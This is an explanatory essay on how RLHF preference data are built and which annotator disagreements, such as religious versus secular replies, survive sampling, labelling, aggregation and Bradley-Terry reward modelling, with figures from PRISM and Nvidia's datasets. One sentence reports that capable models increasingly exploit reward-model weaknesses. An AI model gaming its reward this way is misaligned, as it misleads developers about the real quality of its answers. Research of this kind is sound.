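# Which disagreements among people reach the preference data that train AI models

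## How preference data are made

Preference data are records of people's choices between responses from an AI model. Developers use them to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write more responses like the ones people chose. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In RLHF, the score comes indirectly from people.

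Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the modern form of the method, known as RLHF, to a 2017 experiment with Atari games, and its standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022. RLHF helps turn a language model that can only continue text, as it does after its first training on web text, into one that answers requests. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one large model without this further training supplied George W. Bush and then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders. A model with RLHF and related training answered in two sentences and stopped. RLHF uses people's comparisons of answers because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, and Lambert points out that this is far easier than writing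 a good one.

The preference pipeline is the steps that turn such judgements into training data. It is easiest to understand by following a single comparison through it.

### One comparison from start to finish

A comparison begins with a prompt, the user request that the responses answer. Lambert illustrates differences of style with the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." Annotators, the people who compare or rate responses, write some prompts while talking with the model. Users of a chat product write others, and language models generate more from a few seed examples.

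Next, a model writes two or more responses to the prompt, called candidates. The model chooses words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. In Lambert's example, one response is blunt (practise your slides, get some sleep, stop overthinking) and the other is warm (that sounds stressful, do one quick run-through, then let yourself rest). Developers prefer candidates from a recent version of the model they are training, because each model has its own habits and labels on another model's responses help less. They therefore collect data in rounds. According to Lambert, a contract with a data vendor typically involves weekly batches over six weeks, a smaller contract costs around $500,000, and much of the early data is thrown away.

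If there are more than two candidate responses, a person or a rule then picks which ones to compare. InstructGPT's annotators judged larger sets. A set of k responses yields k(k−1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give six (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*). Another common rule pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

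Few developers publish how people compare a pair of responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the process for a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia. Annotators working through the vendor Scale AI first rated each response on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose one of seven options: the first response is much better, better or slightly better, the same three grades for the second response, or neither response is valid. The researchers left out a tie option to keep annotators from staying neutral. Annotators also wrote down their reasons. One annotator's recorded judgement of a pair is called a label, and the vendor's instructions called for three to five independent labels per pair.

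Aggregation turns those several labels into one. Suppose four annotators read the two answers to the panicking speaker and give scores of 2, 2, 1 and −1, where positive numbers favour the warm answer and negative numbers the blunt one. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels, averaged them and rounded the result. In this example, the average of 2, 2 and 1 is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the final label favours the warm answer and does not reflect the one annotator who preferred the blunt answer. They also dropped the 10% of tasks on which even the three closest labels lay more than two points apart, and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, because they regarded a near-zero average as a likely source of noise. That left 7,118 pairs.

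In many projects, only one person labels each pair, so there is nothing to aggregate. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats this as typical. It starts from a dataset with four labels per comparison, two from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and draws one at random to imitate normal RLHF data.

### The reward model and its single score

Training needs a score for every response that the language model tries out, far more than people could label. So developers fit a reward model to the labels. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. The link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

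P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the warm answer scores 2.0 and the blunt one 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the formula gives a 60% chance that an annotator picks the warm answer. A gap of 3 would give 95%, and a gap of 0 would give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102.0 and 101.6 would also give 60%.

The training procedure infers scores from annotators' choices. For each comparison, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.51 if the annotator chose the warm answer and 0.91 if the annotator chose the blunt one. The procedure then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

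The standard version gives strong and slight preferences the same weight. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of accounting for strength. The best method multiplied each penalty by the strength of the preference, so one annotator saying "much better" counted as much as three saying "slightly better".

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts and this last stage used 31,000. Nobody labels the new responses, so the annotators' judgments reach the language model only through the scores. The preference dataset can be small. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on 6,766 pairs, then used it to improve a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama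 family.

The formula has one r_A and one r_B, with no index for who is judging. Suppose a hundred people see the two answers to the panicking speaker. Sixty want warmth and would choose the warm answer every time, while forty find it cloying and would choose the blunt one every time. The scores that best fit their labels are 0.4 apart, because that gap gives a probability of 60%. The best-fitting gap is also 0.4 if a single person who can't decide compares the answers a hundred times and picks the warm one sixty times. Both cases produce the same reward model, so no one can tell from the scores whether people disagreed or one person was undecided.

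This example generously assumes that all hundred labels get into the data. If a majority vote comes first, the data show only that the warm answer won. If each pair gets a single label, the 60/40 split can appear only as a pattern across many similar comparisons.

Lambert writes that preference modelling at best squeezes "a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function", and he lists among the field's open questions whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal. The Bradley-Terry model does little to answer that question, because it treats every departure from the scores as randomness in the choice. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut from 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but it solves the same optimisation problem and so doesn't avoid the difficulty.

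### Measuring how far annotators agree

Researchers usually report disagreement as a single statistic of inter-annotator agreement. The simplest, the percentage of comparisons on which two annotators gave the same answer, overstates agreement because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

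Dsouza and Kovatchev's figures show how much difference it makes to correct for chance agreement. They had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, label 720 comparisons from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Two people labelled each comparison, choosing the first response, the second or neither, and they gave the same answer 59% of the time. Across all labels, annotators chose the first response 43% of the time, the second 37% and "neither" 20%. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on about 36% of comparisons (0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20²). The annotators' agreement therefore exceeded chance by 23 percentage points out of a possible 64, which gives a kappa of about 0.36.

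The published figure is 0.40 because Dsouza and Kovatchev used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It treats "first" against "neither" as a smaller disagreement than "first" against "second". On longer scales, the weights often grow with the square of the distance, so a disagreement of four steps counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one step. This suits labels that record strength as well as direction, where "slightly better" against "better" is only a small disagreement.

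A low kappa can come from a conflict of values, but it can equally come from tired annotators, vague instructions or people who don't much care which answer wins. Dsouza and Kovatchev had annotators both choose between responses and rate each response alone. The preference implied by a person's ratings matched their direct choice on only 60% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.50. Agreement between two different people was 59%, with a kappa of 0.40. The two tasks differ, so the mismatch within a person isn't a pure measure of wavering. Still, people were only modestly more consistent with themselves than with each other, so the waverer in the Bradley-Terry example is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

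A high kappa can also mislead, because it depends on what the researchers removed before computing it. Wang and colleagues' raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489, which they call moderate. Keeping the three most similar labels per task and dropping the widely spread tasks raised it to 0.843, and dropping the averages of zero raised it to 0.878. They present this as evidence that the data are reliable, and for training a reward model they may well be. But as a measure of how much the annotators agreed, the filtered kappa is nearly circular, because the filter removes labels on which they differed. Similarly, in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the kappa for direction and strength together rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when they excluded the comparisons with the largest gaps, about 13% of the total.

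### Where human judgement still counts in 2026

RLHF was the centre of this kind of training when ChatGPT appeared, but it is now one method among several. The largest newcomer is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it as usually applied to mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), such rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check, whereas reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need labels and can be opaque. A method between these two has an AI system grade each response against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. AI annotators also now do much of the comparing that people used to do. Lambert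 estimates that an AI label costs less than a cent, while a human label costs a dollar or more.

Current models mix these sources. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage that runs both kinds of reinforcement learning together and sends each sample to either an automatic verifier or a reward model. For Super, the larger model, the developers then trained a set of specialist "teacher" models and had a single student model learn from all of them. The alignment teacher, which handles chat and calibration to human preferences, was trained mainly by RLHF, on a blend that included newly collected preference data. The student learned from this teacher on 20% of its prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

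Nvidia's developers now use generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. These models keep the single-score assumption, at least in the version that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes. That reward model is trained to match one "ground-truth" ranking and one "ground-truth" score per response, and much of that ground truth comes from human preference datasets. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as language models grow more capable, they increasingly find and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that having the reward model reason reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Nvidia's developers also mixed RLHF data into the training of their instruction-following and factuality specialist, to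 keep it helpful and in line with human preferences while it trained on narrower tasks.

People still judge the behaviour that no program can check, such as tone, warmth, how much to say, how to refuse a request and what counts as good advice. According to Lambert, preference training mainly teaches models style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". The proportion of human to AI labels behind the latest commercial models is not public. Academic comparisons often find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, but Lambert says the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

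## What it takes for a disagreement to be recorded

People's values often conflict on judgements that no program can check. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one about how healing takes time. A developer can collect thousands of comparisons without recording any of this disagreement.

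### From a conflict to a record of it

A disagreement exists in the population if some people would prefer one kind of response and others the opposite kind. The pipeline puts it to annotators if they have to choose between responses that differ on it. Annotators express it if their labels differ because they hold these opposing preferences. It is recoverable if someone with only the finished dataset can tell that both preferences were present.

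A disagreement counts as recorded only if it can be recovered from the dataset. If people in the population have conflicting values but some stage of the pipeline keeps that conflict out of the dataset, the disagreement is suppressed, even if no one meant to suppress it.

Annotators can express a disagreement that nobody can later recover. The public versions of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset and of MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, originally held only the combined labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual labels with support from the datasets' creators. Until then, outside users could not see thousands of the annotators' disagreements.

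For a value conflict to get from the population into the dataset, five conditions have to hold, in this order:

1. A prompt raises the conflict.
2. The candidate responses to that prompt differ on it.
3. Annotators see a pair of responses that differ on it.
4. People from both sides label that pair.
5. The split survives aggregation.

The losses multiply, so a pipeline that does moderately well at every stage can still lose nearly everything.

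### The chain in numbers

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer collects 10,000 comparisons, and 500 of them (5%) have prompts that raise a conflict between religious and secular outlooks. Suppose also that 40% of annotators want a religious response, 60% want a secular one, and they all always vote for the kind they want.

Each prompt gets four candidate responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when models sampled in the ordinary way, only 15% of such sets contained at least one response with traditional values. At that rate, only 75 of the 500 comparisons would come from sets with such a response. If one of the four candidates is religious, three of the six possible pairs include it, so a randomly chosen pair would include it half the time, leaving 37.5 comparisons on average.

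If three annotators label each pair, all three are religious with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and all three are secular with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The group therefore includes both religious and secular annotators with probability 0.72, which leaves 27 pairs with a visible split. A majority vote then replaces each split with a single winner.

| Stage | 15% of sets hold a religious response | 60% do |
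|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Prompt raises the conflict | 500 | 500 |
| Candidates differ on it | 75 | 300 |
| Annotators see a differing pair | 37.5 | 150 |
| Both sides are among three annotators | 27 | 108 |
| Split visible after a majority vote | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column uses the coverage that the same researchers reached by asking a model for several responses at once, with diverse values. This coverage quadruples every number from the third row on, except the last.

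A dataset can record a disagreement about a pair of responses only if more than one annotator compares them, however good the candidate responses are. Two well-known datasets, Anthropic's HH and the more international PRISM, have one annotator per prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has at least ten annotators on 2,582 of its prompts.

A split is more likely to show when more people label each pair, but with a fixed number of labels, the developer can then label fewer pairs. The last column of the next table is for a total of 10,000 labels, with 15% coverage.

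| Annotators per pair | Both sides appear (40/60 population) | Both sides appear (10/90 population) | Visible splits from 10,000 labels (40/60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 48% | 18% | 9 |
| 3 | 72% | 27% | 9 |
| 5 | 91% | 41% | 6.8 |
| 10 | 99% | 65% | 3.7 |

For a given budget, using two or three annotators per pair records the most disagreements. But a two-to-one vote is very weak evidence of how large either side is, and with so few annotators, small minorities usually go unseen. Ten labels per pair give a rough idea of the proportions, but the same budget then covers a tenth as many prompts as single labels would.

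Single labels and majority votes still leave weaker evidence of the disagreement. With one label per pair, the secular response would win about 22 of the 37.5 pairs and the religious one about 15. With a majority vote of three, the secular response would win about 65% of the pairs, because a random trio sometimes has a religious majority. Someone who could find these pairs among the 10,000 would notice that neither kind of response always wins. But undecided people who each lean 60/40 toward the secular response would produce the same pattern, including the 72% of trios that disagree, as with the answers to the panicking speaker.

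### What anonymous choices can identify

For each prompt and pair of responses, comparison data encode the probability that one response is chosen over the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats this probability as the basic content of such data, whatever process generated them. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out exactly how much it leaves undetermined.

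Their model assumes that every annotator has a stable type. For a given pair, the type fixes the chances that the annotator prefers the first response, prefers the second or prefers neither. An annotator who prefers neither but has to choose tosses a fair coin. Three quantities describe the population:

- μ is the average lean, from −1 (everyone prefers the second response) to 1 (everyone prefers the first).
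- τ is persistent disagreement, the variance of that lean between types.
- α is the share of judgements that are really "neither".

Under anonymous forced choice, the first response wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. The theorem is that the data determine μ and nothing else. Any values of α and τ are possible as long as

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If the secular response wins 60% of the time, μ is 0.2. At least three very different populations fit:

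| Population | τ | α | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the secular response 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 60% firmly secular, 40% firmly religious | 0.96 | 0 | 48% | 0% |
| 20% firmly secular, 80% with no preference | 0.16 | 0.8 | 48% | 40% |

Adding more annotators wouldn't help, because all three populations produce the same anonymous labels. The last column shows what would help. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two disagreement rates is exactly τ/2, so asking some annotators the same question twice reveals persistent disagreement. Letting annotators answer "neither" reveals α, and both methods are needed to recover all three quantities.

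The proof for repeated questions assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their type is fixed. But people remember their first answer and may repeat it to be consistent, which would make those who waver appear to hold stable views. A high τ also doesn't establish a conflict of values. Two people who read the instructions differently would disagree just as steadily, so other evidence is needed to tell a difference in values from a difference in interpretation.

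In the simulations, each comparison had 512 anonymous labels, plus the repeats and the "neither" labels. Real datasets have far fewer labels per comparison, so anyone who wants to estimate τ from them has to pool many similar prompts.

Pooling by itself doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider people who score a response by a weighted sum of its features, such as how religious or how detailed it is. Each person makes one choice between two responses. If half the people have exactly the opposite weights from the other half, choices split 50/50 on every possible pair. Even with infinitely many people and prompts, the result would be the same as for a population that cares about none of the features.

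Offering three responses instead of two can reveal a disagreement that pairs miss. Take a religious, a neutral and a secular response, and suppose half the people score them 2, 0 and −2 while the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits evenly. But when people pick a favourite from all three, under the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, the religious and secular responses get about 44% each and the neutral one gets 12%. Indifferent people would give each a third, so the neutral response's low share shows that people disagree.

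Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics, and it has conditions:

- Extreme weights must be rare enough.
- The features of the responses must vary in every direction.
- What people see must not depend on their type.

The last two requirements are hard to meet. If no candidate response ever expresses a religious view, the features don't vary in that direction and a third option adds nothing. In Community Alignment, annotators supplied every prompt after the first turn of a conversation, so their outlook could affect which comparisons they saw.

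Offering users three options instead of two brought modest gains in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. For the opposite personalities, their method was 52% and 55% accurate when users chose between two options, and 58% accurate for both when users chose among three. A version that knew each user's personality reached 76% and 77%.

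Despite the impossibility result, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that anonymous pairwise choices almost always identify a population of exactly two types, if each type follows the Bradley-Terry model and there are at least five items. The exceptions have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would practically never hit one, but they include the case of two equal camps with opposite preferences.

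Still, the theorem assumes that the exact win rate of every pair is known. Five responses make ten pairs, but most preference datasets have only a few labels on one to six pairs per prompt. The theorem also assumes only two types, which is a strong assumption about a real population.

### What annotator identities add

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the annotator's identity as "hidden context", information that affects the labels but never reaches the reward model. Keeping an anonymous ID number beside each label restores part of this context. In the illustration, a person from a firm camp takes the same side on every religious-versus-secular prompt, while two labels from the same waverer match only 52% of the time.

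Nobody has to ask the same question twice if enough people answer similar questions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that standard estimation methods can't learn from anonymous data how far different types of user diverge on a pair of responses. It also shows that linking two labels by the same person is enough to estimate this divergence, because a model can learn from the linked labels how often two choices occur together.

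The number of linked labels depends on coverage and on how many comparisons each annotator makes. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Suppose the illustration has one label per pair, and pairs are assigned to annotators at random. With 15% coverage and 19 comparisons per annotator, the expected number of cases in which one person labels two of the relevant pairs is about one in the whole dataset. With 67 comparisons each, it is between four and five at the same coverage and about 74 at 60% coverage. In those 74 cases, firm camps would produce 74 matches and waverers about 38, so the two would be easy to tell apart. Annotator IDs therefore help little if almost no relevant pairs remain after the earlier stages.

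A person's choices on other topics can fill some of the gap, because they may predict the person's choice on this one. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, give an algorithm that groups users by patterns in their choices, then estimates one set of preferences per group. *Preference Completion* (2015) shows that if a few shared factors explain everyone's tastes, a modest number of comparisons per person is enough to predict the rest of their choices.

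These results depend on the shared structure being real and on people answering enough questions. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) studies a setting where people judge items by distance from a personal ideal point in a space with d dimensions. It shows that if nobody makes more than d comparisons, a researcher can typically learn nothing about how people in general measure that distance, however many people take part, because each new person adds another unknown ideal point.

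### Cases that strain the definition

Given a choice between a religious and a secular condolence written by an AI, an atheist and a devout believer may both choose the secular one. The atheist thinks the religious one is false, and the believer thinks a machine should not talk about God, so they give the same label despite their conflicting values. Researchers have studied something similar in natural language inference, a task in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. *LiTEx* (2025) uses the term "within-label variation" for cases where people choose the same label but explain it differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found it in about 13% of its items. Those annotators differed over how to read a text, so the figure does not estimate how often people with conflicting values choose the same label.

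*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) concludes that even the full distribution of labels can hide how annotators reached them, and recommends collecting written explanations. Annotators explained 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. If the atheist and the believer both gave their reasons there, their disagreement counts as recorded because it can be recovered from the explanations, although a reward model trained only on the labels would still miss it. The two might also choose differently if shown another pair of responses, such as the secular condolence and one that suggests talking to a priest.

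Two people may also dislike everything on offer. Suppose both candidate responses are gentle and secular, but one annotator wants a prayer and another wants only practical advice about the funeral. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare this to offering an apple and a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. If the annotators have to choose, their labels are close to random. If they can answer "neither", both do, and a statistic such as kappa counts that as agreement. Saravanan and colleagues point out that α lumps together ties, refusals and responses that people can't compare. The annotators never got to choose between prayer and practical advice, so the pipeline suppressed that conflict at the second condition, even though the labels look like consensus.

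Some people differ only in how much they care. If two people both prefer the secular reply, one mildly and one intensely, they don't disagree about which reply is better. They may disagree about what to give up for it, but their choices can reveal this only if the secular reply is worse in some other way, such as being less informative.

Strength of preference matters more when the population is split. Suppose that, on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1, 60% of people gain 0.4 from the secular reply and 40% lose 1. The secular reply lowers average satisfaction, but it still wins just over half of comparisons if people choose by a Bradley-Terry rule in which they pick the better option 99% of the time when the satisfaction gap is 1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that no training method can rule out errors of this kind when each person makes only one comparison.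 With choices as reliable as in this example, the best achievable average satisfaction is, in the worst case, about 2.5 times what a training method delivers.

Repeated choices by the same person show how strong a preference is, because people waver more when they care less. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed to rank AI models by average satisfaction grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models, so each halving of the gap adds roughly the same number of repeats. But users rarely provide these repeats. An early dataset from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

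Asking people directly how strong their preference is, as Nvidia did with a seven-option scale, avoids repeated judgments. But people use scales differently. One person may rate three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10, while another who ranks them in the same order rates them 7, 8 and 9.

Finally, a disagreement can go unrecorded because everyone prefers a compromise. If one of four replies to the grieving user mentions both faith and time, believers and secular people may all pick it as the best. The labels are then unanimous, even though the candidates differed and both sides took part. Converting that choice into pairs gives three comparisons, all won by the compromise, and none compares the religious reply with the secular one. A full ranking of the four would have recorded the disagreement.

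Standard training can also rank a compromise first when hardly anyone values it highly. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages only 1, but the medium one wins about 50.3% of comparisons against either, so standard training ranks it first.

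It is hard to tell how often compromise hides a conflict in real data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave 15,000 people in five countries 20 prompts, each with a balanced response, two responses with opposed values and a standard model response. The participants' average scores clustered around the balanced position, with substantial minorities in every direction. But a person could get a middling average either by always choosing the balanced response or by switching between the two opposed responses from prompt to prompt.

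## Prompt sourcing: which questions are ever asked

The worked example in the previous section assumed that 5% of prompts raise a conflict between religious and secular outlooks. The real percentage depends heavily on whether the prompts are taken from logs of real use, written by annotators or researchers, or generated by a language model from a list of values or a survey.

### What people ask in ordinary use

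Prompts taken from chatbot logs show what people want from a chatbot, and most have little to do with politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, had language models classify the user messages in 4.3 million public conversations from three collections, covering 2023 to 2025, and found political content in 3.9% of the conversations. Zu's definition of political content is broad and includes asking how a welfare benefit works or drafting a complaint to an agency. In WildChat, the largest collection, government services made up 18.7% of political conversations and elections only 4.8%. Across all three collections, 65% of political messages asked for information, while 9% gave an opinion or argued.

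The share of conversations that are political also depends on whose logs are counted. It was 3.3% in WildChat, whose users agreed to have their conversations released, but 18.7% in a collection of conversations that people chose to share by link. Within WildChat, it ranged from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. It rose from 2.6% of conversations with a single user message to 12.4% of those with eleven or more, partly because a long conversation has more messages that could be political. A developer who keeps only opening messages misses some of the political messages. After the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans' political conversations also became more opinionated and emotional, and Zu found no similar change elsewhere.

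Many value conflicts have nothing to do with politics, so other studies cover a broader range of conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 44% in which the response depended more on interpretation than on facts. Most of the disagreements these conversations could raise are probably not moral ones. Authenticity was the value users stated most often, and it came up most in marketing copy, fiction and career materials. Efficiency and clarity came next.

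Users stated no value in 55% of these subjective conversations. Huang and colleagues counted only explicit statements, so someone who asked whether to move a parent into a care home would count as stating a value only if they also said what mattered to them. To protect privacy, they also dropped anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so their results leave out the rarest conflicts.

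Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of one million conversations sampled in March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The count excludes questions about general opinions, such as whether abortion is wrong.

Between 4% and 44% of ordinary use touches on politics, personal choices or judgement, depending on what one counts. None of these studies measured whether two people would want different answers to the same prompt, which is what matters for preference data.

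Logs also over-represent the people who use a particular website. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Project*, point out that coding and other practical tasks dominate LMSYS-1M, a well-known collection of a million conversations. The conversations came from a site hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Another dataset had 13,500 volunteers, but only 270 answered its survey. Among the respondents recruited through the chat service Discord, 89% were male and the median age was 26.

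### PRISM: asking for values and controversies

The best evidence on how far instructions change what people ask comes from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. Then 1,396 of them held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models.

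The researchers asked each participant for two conversations of each of three kinds:

- **Unguided:** anything the participant liked.
- **Values guided:** something important to the participant or that represented their values, such as work, religion, family or politics.
- **Controversy guided:** something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

Participants first picked the kind of conversation, then wrote an opening prompt. Up to four models replied in about 50 words or less, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies per turn for the participant to rate. An anonymous ID links every rating to the participant's survey answers.

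Kirk and colleagues then grouped the opening prompts by topic with a clustering algorithm. The counts for some of the 22 topics show how strongly the instructions steered people:

| Topic | Unguided (3,113 conversations) | Values guided (2,460) | Controversy guided (2,438) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 11 | 142 |
| Immigration | 5 | 17 | 109 |
| Gender and LGBTQ+ identity | 17 | 74 | 195 |
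| Israel and Palestine | 32 | 34 | 254 |
| Climate change | 74 | 50 | 69 |
| Religion and spirituality | 43 | 297 | 101 |
| Managing relationships | 130 | 602 | 84 |
| Job search | 171 | 268 | 9 |
| Recipes and cooking | 317 | 29 | 14 |
| Sports, music and television | 413 | 29 | 51 |

Eleven of the 22 topics are familiar political, moral or religious disputes: the first six in the table plus race, economic policy, elections, war and the ethics of killing. They account for 57% of controversy-guided conversations, 30% of values-guided ones and 8% of unguided ones. These shares are minimums because about a third of prompts fitted no topic.

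Another reason the unguided figure may be too low is that participants knew they also had to supply two controversies, so anyone with a contested question in mind had a good reason to save it. But they had also just answered a survey about their values, which could have raised the figure. The unguided prompts therefore only approximate what people ask when nobody steers them.

People also raised different disputes depending on whether they were asked for controversies or values. They mostly drew controversies from the news, but wrote about partners, jobs and God when asked what mattered to them. A developer who asked only for controversial prompts would collect many about Israel and Palestine and fairly few about how much grown children owe their parents.

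These rates can replace the 5% assumed in the worked example. At the unguided rate for religion, about 140 of the 10,000 comparisons would be on the topic instead of 500, and the number of visible splits would fall from 27 to about seven. At the values-guided rate, about 1,200 comparisons would be on religion, with about 65 visible splits. These estimates are rough because not every question about religion divides believers from secular people, and some questions about grief or marriage do.

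The topics people raise also depend on who writes the prompts. Participants born in the US wrote 66 of the 158 prompts on abortion but 10 of the 131 on immigration. Those born in the UK, who wrote slightly fewer prompts overall, wrote 13 on abortion and 46 on immigration. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants did.

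These differences are real but fairly small. Kirk and colleagues tested 638 associations between identity and topic, and 73 were significant at the 99% level, when chance alone would produce about six. But identity and the kind of conversation together explained on average only 3% of the variation in whether someone chose a topic. A more diverse group of annotators therefore helps less at this stage than one might expect, and much less than changing the instructions does.

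In PRISM, people from different backgrounds wrote many of the same prompts. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked near-identical versions of "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred different responses even when their prompts were this similar. So although each conversation has a single annotator, pooling matching prompts can recover some disagreements, at least where the responses differ. PRISM's responses were rather similar to one another, which limits how much pooling can recover.

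The choice of prompts also affects which models win. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the reverse pattern. Even the model with the highest win rate among US participants was chosen only 45% of the time when it was an option. GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on LM Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), possibly because LM Arena users ask more about coding, though the two groups of people also differ.

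PRISM's participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them wrote in English. A conflict that mainly divides people in rural Indonesia is therefore unlikely to appear in the data, whatever instructions participants receive.

### Prompts built to contain a conflict

Researchers can write prompts about a disagreement themselves instead of waiting for users to raise it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI uses them to test ChatGPT, but the same method could supply a preference dataset. The method covers the chosen topics evenly, but OpenAI chose them from the platforms of the main US parties and from prominent cultural issues, so a dispute that matters in Nigeria but not in the United States would be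 missing. The prompts in CoVal, a preference dataset, also started from a document, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

Logs of real conversations can help in choosing which issues to include. *IssueBench* (2025) takes 212 political issues from five datasets of such conversations, frames each in three ways and inserts each framing into 3,916 templates for writing requests, which gives 2,490,576 prompts. Every issue gets 11,748 prompts, no matter how rarely users raised it, but the method can't add an issue that is absent from the logs.

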